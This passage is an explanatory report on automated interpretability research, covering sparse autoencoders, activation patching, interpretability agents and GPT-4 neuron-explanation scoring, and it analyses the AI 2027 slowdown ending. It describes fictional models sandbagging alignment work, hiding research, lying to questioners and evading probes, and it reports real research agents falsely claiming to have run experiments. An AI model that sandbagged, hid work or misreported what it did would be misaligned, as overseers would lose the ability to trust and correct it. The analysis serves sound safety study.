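# Automated interpretability research by AI systems, and whether it could make interpretability progress fast

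## What interpretability research does, and which steps AI can take over

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network's internal parts represent and how they combine to produce an output. The field exists because developers do not write a network's abilities by hand. They write a training procedure, which adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve its outputs. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), in almost all cases developers do not understand the resulting mechanisms.

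People did nearly all interpretability research by hand at first, but AI systems now do parts of it. Language models write descriptions of a network's components, and AI agents choose and run experiments on other models. How much this matters depends on whether AI labour could turn years of interpretability progress into months, and whether people could tell if the explanations AI systems write are true. One ending of AI 2027, a 2025 forecast written as a story, depends on both being possible.

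### Neurons, weights and circuits

A neuron takes in numbers from earlier neurons, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function. One common function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The function's output is the neuron's activation.

*Zoom In*, a 2020 essay that argued for studying networks neuron by neuron, describes an image-recognition network that detects cars by combining wheels and windows. In a toy version with invented numbers, one neuron detects wheels, another detects windows, and both feed a third neuron that detects cars. The weight from wheels to car is 1, the weight from windows to car is 0.5, and the car neuron subtracts a constant 1 from its sum. On a photograph of a car, the wheel neuron has activation 3 and the window neuron 2, so the car neuron has activation 3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 3. On a photograph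 of a house with windows but no wheels, the car neuron has activation 0 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.

A network's activations change with every picture, but its weights stay fixed after training. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares the weights to a program's compiled instructions. The weights determine everything the network does but are very hard to read.

The three neurons and the weights between them form a circuit, a set of connected parts that together carry out one task. Circuits in language models can also include attention heads. Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and process them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another, and a block of neurons, which transforms the information at each position. Both add their output to a running total that later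 layers use. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) cites as a landmark a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model. That circuit identifies indirect objects. For example, after "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary".

### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

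In the toy example, each concept has its own neuron. Real neurons are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in the image network Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

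So researchers often study features instead. A feature is a direction in the network's activations that represents some property of the input or output. In a layer with 512 neurons, the activations are a list of 512 numbers, and a direction is a particular weighted combination of those neurons.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by packing unrelated ones together. For example, a layer with two neurons could store three features by giving them directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The reading for each feature is the dot product of the layer's state and the feature's direction (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates), with negative results set to zero. When only the feature at (1, 0) is present, the state is (1, 0), and the readings for the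 three features are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. When the features at (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.87) occur together, the state is (0.5, 0.87), and each of them reads 0.5 when it should read 1. So the packing works as long as few features are present at once. But the first neuron now responds to all three features, so its value alone doesn't show which ones are present.

Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without it. Bricken and colleagues prove this with a small example, in which a single on-off neuron represents four features that never occur together and each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average loss (the penalty that training reduces) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two,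 the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favors the neuron that responds to two features. A 2026 claim that most neurons have one main meaning disputes the premise that neurons are generally polysemantic.

The standard tool for pulling features apart is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE: a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. In the notation of Bricken and colleagues,

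$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the layer's list of activations, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the activation of that feature on this input. A one-layer encoder computes the $f_i$, and training minimises

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(\mathbf{x})|$$

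where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the rebuilt activation. The left-hand term punishes bad reconstruction. The right-hand term punishes the use of many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ must keep length 1, since otherwise the SAE could dodge the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $\mathbf{d}_i$ to match.

Bricken and colleagues applied dictionary learning to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of the model's activations, and found many features that were much easier to interpret than the neurons. They took no position on whether networks are really made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

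SAEs lose a significant amount of information. Sharkey and colleagues report a test in which researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features. The model's language performance fell to that of a model trained with about 10% as much computing power. SAEs also describe activations without explaining how the model's weights produce them. Their features are unlabeled, so a person or an AI system has to examine each one and work out what it represents.

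### Two kinds of evidence

One kind of evidence is what makes a part activate. The researcher runs the subject model (the network under study) on a lot of text, keeps the passages that activate the part most, and looks for what they share. This is easy, but it shows only a correlation. A part that is active on legal text may play no role in how the model uses the fact that the text is legal.

The other kind concerns what changes when someone alters the part. In activation patching the researcher replaces an internal activation with one from another input and sees whether the output changes. Barez and colleagues write the effect of a set of parts $S$ on an input $x$ as

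$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]}))$$

where $M$ is some measure of the output and $\tilde{h}_S$ is the replacement activation. Return to the photograph of the car. Put in the wheel neuron's activation from the house photograph, which is 0, and the car neuron drops from 3 to 0: a large effect. Put in the window neuron's activation from the house, which is 2, and nothing changes, because the car photograph gave 2 as well. It would be a mistake to conclude that windows play no part. With a bicycle as the source, where the window activation is 0, the car neuron drops from 3 to 2. Patching results depend on the comparison input, and somebody has to choose it well.

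In steering, a researcher adds a feature's direction $v$ to the activations, $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, and observes how the output changes as the strength $\alpha$ grows. One way to get $v$ is to average the activations on prompts that a model refuses and subtract the average on matched prompts that it answers. Adding this direction can make the model more likely to refuse, and removing it can make the model less likely to. These effects are good evidence that the direction influences refusal, but weaker evidence about how refusal works, because the added vector may act along several paths at once, including some that the model never uses without steering.

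An explanation can fit one kind of evidence but not the other. *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, a LessWrong post, reports a manual check of automatic explanations for 50 SAE features, which found that 38% were faulty. Some of the faulty explanations described the text on which the feature was active, when the feature's actual function was to shape the next token. AI agents seem to be better at analysing activations than at altering them. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tested ten agent set-ups on 20 research tasks, found them close to an expert baseline at telling concepts apart in the activations but well behind it at steering.

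### The steps of a study

A typical study has six steps, which are hard for different reasons. Some are hard because they involve a lot of work, and extra AI workers help with these almost in proportion to their number. Others need judgement, and AI labour helps to the extent that the AI's judgement is good. When nobody can reliably tell whether a step has succeeded, more labour produces more claims but possibly no more knowledge.

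1. Choose a part to study, or a behaviour to explain. This is mostly judgement. Networks do not divide neatly into neurons, attention heads or layers, and how to divide them correctly is, for Sharkey and colleagues, a central unsolved problem. They add that researchers have picked behaviours which are simple to define, so that published successes make the work look easier than it is. A program can rank a million features by some score of importance. Whether the score picks out what matters is another question.

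2. Collect evidence. Here the trouble is volume. *Zoom In* asked readers to imagine spending "thousands of hours" on tracing neurons and their connections. Software now does much of this, and the work suits AI labour unusually well: *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on research agents, calls the field a "dream problem" for them, because most experiments need only a model and some computing power.

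3. Form a hypothesis. For a single feature this means reading a few dozen passages and spotting the pattern, a modest act of judgement that someone must repeat for every feature in the dictionary. Language models can do a good deal of it. For a circuit it is much harder. Sharkey and colleagues describe researchers who rely on intuition, design custom experiments and go round the loop several times, after which the published paper usually presents only the final description. An AI system that learns from papers probably sees little of the process it would have to imitate.

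4. Test the hypothesis. Any one experiment gives a fairly clear result, and running thousands is a matter of volume. Designing a test that could prove the hypothesis wrong takes judgement, and *SAEScientist-Bench* found that good counterexamples and careful reading of results mattered more than the amount of exploration. What the field lacks is an agreed score for a whole explanation. In the LessWrong post, an agent with tools only matched the scores of a simpler automatic method, and human experts with a full set of tools scored lower than both. Perhaps the experts were worse. Since a check by hand had already found so many faults in the automatic explanations, a flaw in the score seems at least as likely. One partial remedy is the planted mechanism, a computation that researchers deliberately build into a test model so that they know the right answer in advance.

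5. Join the findings into an account of a behaviour. Researchers ask whether a circuit reproduces what the full network does, whether it contains anything unnecessary, and whether it leaves anything out. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. They also tell a cautionary story about small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. In 2023 one team published a careful explanation of the learned algorithm. In 2024 another team argued that it was incomplete and offered a different one, and in 2025 a third showed that both were incomplete. All three had done serious work, and nothing available in 2023 would have told the first team that it had not finished.

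6. Use the account, for instance to predict what a model will do, change its behaviour or watch it for signs of deception. Success is easiest to see here when the use is concrete. It is very easy for researchers to fool themselves without an objective task, warns *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk that argues for grounding research in such tasks. The hard uses are the ones that matter most for safety. "We found no deception circuit" is a weak claim if the search covered 30% of the network's computation, and at present nobody can say with confidence what share a search has covered.

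### Three degrees of automation

The lowest degree of automation is a fixed pipeline, a program that performs the same operations in the same order every time. The classic one collects text that strongly activates a feature, then has an AI system called the explainer model propose a description of the feature. A model then predicts the feature's activations on new text from that description alone, and the simulation score measures how well the predictions correlate with the real activations. Such a pipeline can process many features, but it can't change its approach in response to an odd result.

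An interpretability agent is an AI system that chooses and runs its own experiments with tools, over many steps. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes the instructions for one. The agent is given a component to study, such as a particular attention head in layer 6, along with descriptions of the available tools and some initial results. It must state the purpose of each experiment before running it, and finish with a single hypothesis about what the component does. The agents in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) propose competing explanations, test them on prompts written for the purpose, and also search for new features. Such agents are already in everyday use, though people still decide what to study. In *You and Your Research Agent*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes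 several months of research with them and says its most important tool is a shared notebook in which an agent can run code.

At the highest degree of automation, the AI system sets its own research questions. *Mechanist* (2026) comes close. A coordinating program directs four agents, which propose hypotheses, run experiments with a library of 32 interpretability methods, verify the results, and decide whether to revise the hypothesis or the experiment. A separate model, GPT-5.4, reviews the work during revision. But the hypotheses start from a user's request, so a person still chooses the topic.

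Each degree of automation hands over more of the judgement, but none supplies the missing measure of success, and they may even make its absence a bigger problem. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* describes agents that claimed to have run ablations (experiments that remove a part to see what breaks) when their code showed otherwise. A person can catch this error in one report by reading the code, but with ten thousand reports some of the checking would have to be automatic too. According to the talk, the tools to evaluate automatic checkers do not yet exist.

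## What the AI 2027 slowdown ending asks of AI-run interpretability

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its AI research. In October 2027 the story splits. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using a model that secretly works against it, and AI eventually replaces humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts that model down after learning that it had hidden its interpretability research, and builds a new line of models that people can check, at least at the start. This plan soon needs AI systems that can read the reasoning of other AI systems.

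Kokotajlo and colleagues measure research speed with a multiplier on algorithmic progress, which comes from better training methods rather than more chips. At a multiplier of 10, one month of research with AI help yields as much progress as ten months without it.

### Interpretability before the vote

OpenBrain's Spec is a document that sets out the goals and rules its models should follow. OpenBrain can train a model on the Spec, but it can't check whether the model has taken on those goals or has only learned to behave in ways that earn good ratings. Settling the question would require mechanistic interpretability, and in late 2025, early in the story, the techniques are not good enough.

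In the story, the problem gets harder in March 2027. Earlier models reason by writing text that people can read, called a chain of thought. A new model, Agent-3, also passes long lists of numbers from one step of its reasoning to the next, a method called neuralese. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, and neuralese could carry more than 1,000 times as much. To learn what Agent-3 is thinking, researchers have to ask it for a translation or try to interpret the numbers with limited interpretability tools.

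By April the safety team is trying two kinds of interpretability. In the bottom-up kind, it traces circuits in Agent-3, which has trillions of parameters. The team finds some circuits for memory and for retrieving knowledge but is far from a full understanding of the model. In the high-level kind, it uses probes, which are detectors trained on a model's activations. OpenBrain trains them on many examples of bad behavior, such as plotting against people or planting backdoors in code, and runs them while the model works.

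Agent-4 arrives in September 2027. A single copy running at human speed is better at AI research than any person, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times that speed. Together they make about a year of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 also has goals of its own, and it deliberately does poor work on the small share of alignment research that might solve the alignment problem or expose Agent-4.

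In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 tests Agent-4, but bottom-up interpretability is "too hard even for Agent-3". Probes work better, and they indicate that copies of Agent-4 think about deception and AI takeover quite a lot, sometimes when their task gives them no reason to. But the probes also raise false alarms, and OpenBrain can't easily tell whether any of the alarms are real. If, hypothetically, a probe checked each of the 300,000 copies once a day and raised a false alarm 1% of the time, a perfectly loyal Agent-4 would set off 3,000 alarms a day.

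Another clue comes when Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4 and they do better on some alignment tasks, which is odd unless Agent-4 had been trying to do those tasks badly. The safety team writes a memo and asks to suspend Agent-4. Company leaders consider the evidence circumstantial, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*, and the government joins company leaders in an Oversight Committee.

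### The questioning of Agent-4

The committee votes 6–4 to slow down. It leaves Agent-4 running for now but locks the memory bank that half a million copies share, so the copies have to send each other English messages on Slack. Many of them must invent new lies to protect old ones. Weaker models, fast enough to read every message, look for these lies, and the alignment team uses them to train a new lie detector. Kokotajlo and colleagues add in a footnote that OpenBrain already had lie detectors but had ignored them because they raised so many false alarms.

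OpenBrain has about ten researchers with at least a year's experience in aligning superhuman systems. It now brings in several dozen more from outside to review Agent-4's interpretability research. They isolate frozen versions of the model from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, and ask each the same questions. The copies all give the same simple evasion, that the techniques are too complicated for humans. But the questioners are interpretability experts, and when they press for details, the copies can't coordinate a story and contradict each other.

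The team then runs the new lie detector over Agent-4's earlier statements and concludes that Agent-4 "has mostly solved mechanistic interpretability" and hid the results so that it could align the next AI system to itself instead of to the Spec. This finally persuades OpenBrain's leaders to shut Agent-4 down and bring back older models such as Agent-3.

Questioning the copies separately can expose lies because honest copies would agree on the details without rehearsal, since they would be describing the same research, while dishonest copies would have to make the details up. But copies of one model have the same or nearly the same weights, so they could easily make up the same lie, as they did with their first evasion. Copies can also contradict each other without lying, since a version from two weeks ago had done less of the research. Even when a contradiction does expose a lie, it doesn't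 show what the truth is. To conclude that the model has mostly solved interpretability, the team needs its lie detector to be reliable, and it has only just built the detector.

### From Safer-1 to Safer-4

The enlarged team pursues dozens of research agendas. The one that gets the most resources is faithful chain of thought, which makes models reason in English again and avoids training their thoughts to look nice. (A model rewarded for nice-looking thoughts might learn to hide the others.)

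The result is Safer-1, which starts from the pretraining of Agent-2, an older model, and has no neuralese. Other programs paraphrase its thoughts so that it can't easily hide a code in its choice of words. On large tasks, separate copies make, explain and carry out the plans. Safer-1 is still misaligned, because its training is largely the same as before, but people can generally follow its thinking, so they would quickly notice any substantial plotting. According to a footnote in the same edition, Agent-4 helps to train Safer-1, even though the main text has already described Agent-4's shutdown.

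| Model | Date in the story | Research speed-up | Who can read its reasoning | What people rely on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer-1 | October 2027 | 20x (Agent-4 had reached 70x) | People | Its chain of thought |
| Safer-2 | January 2028 | About that of Agent-4 in October | People | Its chain of thought |
| Safer-3 | February 2028 | 200x | Safer-2 | Safer-2's oversight and a safety case |
| Safer-4 | April 2028 | No figure | Presumably Safer-3 | A safety case and tests, mostly written by AIs |

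Safer-2 is the first aligned model in the series. To develop it, hundreds of alignment researchers use Safer-1 as a test bed. They try a training method, read the resulting model's thoughts to see which parts of the Spec it has taken on, and try again, producing many misaligned models along the way. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest the final method might include techniques such as limiting what the model knows about its own situation during parts of training, having AIs debate each other, and using perhaps 40% of the computing budget for alignment training instead of 1%.

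Safer-3 again uses a more advanced design, similar to Agent-4's. People can no longer read its reasoning, but Safer-2 can, so it "should be possible" to make Safer-3 aligned and controlled. The researchers also have a safety case for it, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use, and they are comfortable letting it design its successor. They plan to repeat this step indefinitely, with earlier models overseeing each new one.

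Safer-4 is far smarter than the best humans in every field. Almost half a million AI researchers work at 40 times human speed, and the human alignment researchers can't keep up. Safer-4's safety case "seems to check out", but AIs wrote most of it and most of the tests. If the humans have missed something, they will not find out until it is too late. Some of the human researchers beg for more time, but OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind.

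### What the plot takes for granted

The three assumptions below connect these events and are inferred from the plot. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not list them, though parts of each are explicit in the story.

**The ending assumes that AI systems can make the discoveries.** Agent-3 fails to solve interpretability, but Agent-4 mostly solves it within weeks. AIs also do most of the intellectual work on the Safer models, which would have taken hundreds of top human researchers many years. The story doesn't explain how anyone knows that Agent-4 succeeded, and the field has no agreed measure of success. Agent-4 could have tested its understanding by shaping its successor's goals, as it wanted to, but in this ending it never gets to try. A lie detector can only show whether a model believes what it claims, so Agent-4 would pass if it mistakenly believed that it had solved interpretability.

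**People must be able to get the discoveries out and understand them.** In *AI 2027*, Agent-4's findings are complicated but "not completely beyond human understanding". Questioning shows that Agent-4 was hiding something valuable, but the story does not describe anyone recovering a working method from it. The team instead switches to models whose thoughts people can read, so human oversight in this ending doesn't clearly depend on solved interpretability until Safer-3. Even if people can follow Agent-4's work, by April 2028 the AIs are tutoring the technical staff "at a maddeningly slow rate" while the research moves out of their reach.

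**Each AI system can check the next one.** The plan needs AI-run interpretability most at this step. The story does not explain how Safer-2 reads Safer-3's reasoning. If Safer-3 reasons in something like neuralese, Safer-2 has to interpret Safer-3's internal states and report on them honestly, and people have to judge the reports without being able to repeat the work.

The same story contains a failed version of this arrangement, in which Agent-3 oversaw Agent-4 but could not read its neuralese. A smaller gap in ability doesn't seem to explain why Safer-2 succeeds in overseeing Safer-3. OpenBrain's research speed multiplier was 25x in August 2027, just before Agent-4, and 70x with Agent-4 in the slowdown ending, a ratio of 2.8. If Safer-2 is at about 70x and Safer-3 at 200x, their ratio is 2.9. Research speed is only a rough measure of how hard a model is to oversee, but these ratios give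 no reason to think Safer-2 has the easier job.

The remaining difference is that Safer-2 is aligned and Agent-3 was not. People believe Safer-2 is aligned because they have read its chain of thought. If that chain of thought left out something important, every later check would be based on the same mistake. Even if it didn't, each handover in a long series of models would have to be very reliable. If each model had a 95% chance of aligning the next one correctly, independently of the others, the chance that ten handovers in a row went well would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To do better, each model would have to catch errors it inherited, or the models would have to become more reliable as the series went on. The plan calls for "ever-more-aligned" AIs but doesn't explain why each would be more aligned than the last.

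The story also shows how a check that relies on AIs can fail. In June 2028 American diplomats claim that DeepCent's newest model, DeepCent-2, is misaligned, and offer a series of tests. The Chinese government has older models build and run them, and the results indicate that DeepCent-2 is aligned. In July DeepCent-2 secretly admits to Safer-4 that it is completely misaligned. Readers learn from the story that Safer-4 really is aligned, but the researchers in April had only the safety case and the tests, and could not have told a good safety case from a subtly bad one.

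### How likely the authors and their critics find it

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them. They then returned to the branching point and wrote the slowdown ending, following what they thought would most likely lead to humans staying in control. They endorse the choice to slow down, but they don't endorse many of the choices that follow or recommend the ending as a plan. They write that it "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions". They also think that many people, most notably at Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for something like it.

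The dates in AI 2027 are also somewhat earlier than its median estimates for artificial general intelligence. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 was the scenario's single most likely year at publication.

Some critics find the ending even less realistic than its authors do. One objection is that Agent-4 should have seen the shutdown coming, perhaps by reading the published scenario, and should have escaped or prepared for it. In the story, Agent-4 sees no need to escape because OpenBrain will let it design the next model as long as it appears aligned. Staying makes sense only if Agent-4 expects not to get caught, but its copies are already setting off alarms before the vote.

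Another objection is that the team arrives at Safer-2 by reading models' thoughts to choose among training methods, which also selects for models whose thoughts merely look good. Suppose the team tries 100 methods. Two produce an aligned model, four produce a misaligned model with clean-looking thoughts, and the other 94 produce models with visibly bad thoughts. Discarding the 94 raises the share of aligned models from 2% to one in three, but the team is still more likely to pick a misaligned model than an aligned one. Kokotajlo and colleagues partly accept this objection. They expect that superhuman AI research will need stronger techniques than avoiding training the thoughts to look nice, and they think researchers will have developed or at least explored such techniques by 2027.

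Critics also doubt that models that reason in readable text can become good enough at research to do what Safer-2 does. Kokotajlo and colleagues treat this as an open question. They write that if the first AIs to automate AI research still reason mostly in faithful English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and their whole story would be more optimistic.

Critics also question the scenario's political assumptions. Warnings about misalignment may stay so ambiguous that leaders learn to ignore them, and a country that rolls back its best model may fall behind. Even in the scenario, the vote to slow down is close, and OpenBrain loses its lead by December 2027. It regains the lead only because the US government uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives it powers over private industry, to move rival companies' chips to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI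 computing power from 20% to 50%.

In 2026 the same team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario of what they think should happen. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it on the Effective Altruism Forum, the US and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade spent partly on solving alignment. In the slowdown ending, about six months pass between the vote and Safer-4.

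## Language models that write explanations of neurons and features

A language model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons, and an SAE can extract millions of features from it. Most current methods for labelling them automatically descend from an OpenAI study, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). The study used GPT-4 to write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, and then to grade the explanations.

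### Explain, simulate, score

The explainer model works only from text that activates the neuron. Bills and colleagues ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they took the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token and gave them to GPT-4 as a list of tokens with their activations, and GPT-4 wrote a short description, such as "days of the week". Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) rebuilt this pipeline and reported these settings in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*.

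Next, a model called the simulator (also GPT-4) receives the description and some new text, but no activations. For each token, it predicts how active the neuron will be on a scale from 0 to 10. The pipeline averages the numbers on this scale, weighted by the probability the simulator gives each one, so if the simulator puts 70% on 10 and 30% on 8, the prediction is 9.4.

The score is the correlation between the real activations $a_t$ and the simulated ones $s_t$ over the tokens $t$:

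$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2 \; \sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}$$

Suppose the description is "days and times" and the new text is "from late Monday to Friday". The real activations on the five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 6, and the simulator predicts 0, 2, 10, 0 and 4, wrongly including a little activity on "late". The means are 2.8 and 3.2. The products of the paired deviations from these means sum to 59.2, and the squared deviations sum to 60.8 for the real activations and 68.8 for the predictions, so the score is 59.2 / √(60.8 × 68.8) ≈ 0.92. A worse description that led the simulator to predict 8 on "late" and 0 everywhere else would score −0.40. Multiplying all the predictions by ten would not change the score, because correlation does not depend on scale.

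Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a small random sample of new text may contain no activations. The published scores are therefore based on ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random, as Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) explain in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*.

Bills and colleagues also had a more demanding test, which asks whether the explanation captures what the neuron contributes to the output. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how far the model's predictions moved. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, give the formula for this ablation score, which in simpler notation is

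$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{sim}}}{D_{\text{avg}}}$$

Both terms measure how far the model's next-token predictions move from their usual values, averaged over many texts. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. $D_{\text{sim}}$ is the shift when the neuron takes its simulated values, and $D_{\text{avg}}$ is the shift when it takes its average value everywhere. If the simulated values shift the predictions by 0.01 and the constant average shifts them by 0.04, the score is 1 − 0.01/0.04 = 0.75. This test takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found was a reasonable stand-in. GPT-4's explanations might have helped the simulator through wording that meant nothing to a human reader, so they also checked human preferences and found that people preferred the explanations with higher scores.

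### How well GPT-4 did

OpenAI's announcement of the study reports that over 1,000 neurons received an explanation that scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. The "vast majority" of the explanations scored poorly, and OpenAI adds that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. In layer 10, the average score was 0.147. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did.

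A low score can mean that the explainer missed a short description of the neuron, or that none exists, perhaps because the neuron is polysemantic. A 2026 re-reading of GPT-2 XL disputes that most of its neurons are polysemantic. Lee and colleagues tested whether the prompt was causing the low scores. The original prompt lists an activation next to every token, which takes four times as many tokens as the text. Their simplest alternative shows the plain text, followed by a list of the words that activated the neuron most. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, it raised the average score on randomly chosen neurons from 0.096 to 0.125 and cut the prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. With GPT-4, the two prompts scored 0.121 and 0.124, a difference within the noise. None of their prompts raised the average for randomly chosen neurons much above 0.12.

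The score also depends a lot on things other than the explanation. Lee and colleagues sampled neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data and explained them again with GPT-4 and the original prompt. This time the neurons averaged 0.23. The team had to use GPT-3.5 as the simulator, because the interface to GPT-4 didn't reveal token probabilities, and a weaker simulator makes worse predictions from the same explanation. Some of the neurons had presumably also passed 0.35 by luck. When five of the authors rated explanations of such neurons without knowing which prompt each came from, those written by GPT-4 with the original prompt received 4.4 out of 5.

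Single neurons may also be the wrong thing to explain. Bills and colleagues searched for directions in the activations that were easier to describe. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it and simulate its activations, then adjusted the direction so that its real activations correlated better with the simulated ones, and repeated this several times. In layer 10 the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of the neurons. That gain is hard to interpret because the search optimised the same score that was used to measure its success. But the SAE work that followed also studied directions instead of single neurons, and most later labelling has been of SAE features.

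OpenAI presented the method as one that would improve along with AI, because better models would write better explanations. Scores rose slowly as the explainer model grew, but fell steeply as the subject model grew. The second trend is worrying for anyone who hopes AI labour will close the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them.

### What a high score can hide

Huang and colleagues audited 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8, interpreting each as a strict claim that the neuron's activation is above zero on text that fits the explanation and on no other text.

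Such a claim can fail because the neuron doesn't activate on text that fits the explanation, or because it activates on text that doesn't fit. They built a test set for each kind of error. For the first, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each one into a sentence. For the second, they searched a large corpus for text that activates the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered it. They checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% valid.

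The neurons were active on 64% of the text that their explanations covered (the precision), and the explanations covered 50% of the text on which the neurons were active (the recall). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons scored 0. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, labelled "color-related words", missed "magenta".

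The test is harsh in one respect, because it counts an activation barely above zero as much as a very strong one, while correlation gives strong activations more weight. Huang and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.1 between F1 and the original score. The error rates are stronger evidence than this correlation, because all 300 neurons had original scores between 0.8 and 1, a range so narrow that it would be hard to rank them well even with a good score.

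They give an example of an explanation that can score perfectly and still be half wrong. A neuron activates only on "2000", but the explanation is "years 2000 and 2001". The five top excerpts all contain "2000", so the simulator gets them right. The error shows up only if at least one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If a share $p$ of excerpts contain "2001", the chance of that is $1-(1-p)^5$, or roughly $5p$ for small $p$. If $p$ is one in a thousand, the error goes undetected 99.5% of the time.

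For the same reason, the score can miss the opposite mistake, an explanation that is too narrow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron is active on 1,000 of the 60,000 excerpts. The 50 strongest are about law and the other 950 are about food. GPT-4 is given five of the law excerpts and writes "legal text". The five random test excerpts include any of the food excerpts less than 8% of the time, so an explanation that leaves out 95% of what the neuron responds to will usually get a high score.

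Bills and colleagues knew of part of the problem, that explanations were too broad. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) finds that most evaluations in which people judge explanations still look only at the inputs that activate a neuron most, and argues for using the correlation with the concept over the neuron's whole range. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) extended simulation to image models and found that existing explanations did poorly under it. It also found several roles in the same neuron that its strongest activations would not have shown. Its own explanations got ablation scores more than three times as high as the older ones.

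Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the labelled neurons in the way the explanations suggest. For a neuron labelled with years, they gave the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is" while setting the neuron to the value it takes when the year is 2000. If the neuron represents the year, the model should answer 2001. They built such tasks for four concepts (numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations), which cover about 80,000 of the explanations. Changing the neurons that GPT-4 had labelled with the concept worked about as well as changing random neurons, except for numbers, where it worked somewhat better. A simple baseline that ranked neurons by how closely their activations tracked the concept's tokens did far better. Even so, it took hundreds of neurons to change an answer, and Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough. The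 failure was therefore due partly to GPT-4's labels and partly to the choice to explain individual neurons.

Some explanations are also too vague to be right or wrong. One of them, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves open whether a question mark should activate the neuron. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be better than English because it has exact rules of interpretation. A program could specify exactly which strings activate a neuron, but people would need training to read it, and part of the appeal of English labels is that anyone can read them.

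### Cheaper tests for millions of features

Simulation is slow because it requires a prediction for every token. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, replaced it with easier questions. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) still had a language model read activating text and write a label, but introduced five new ways to score the label. Other researchers have widely adopted two of them.

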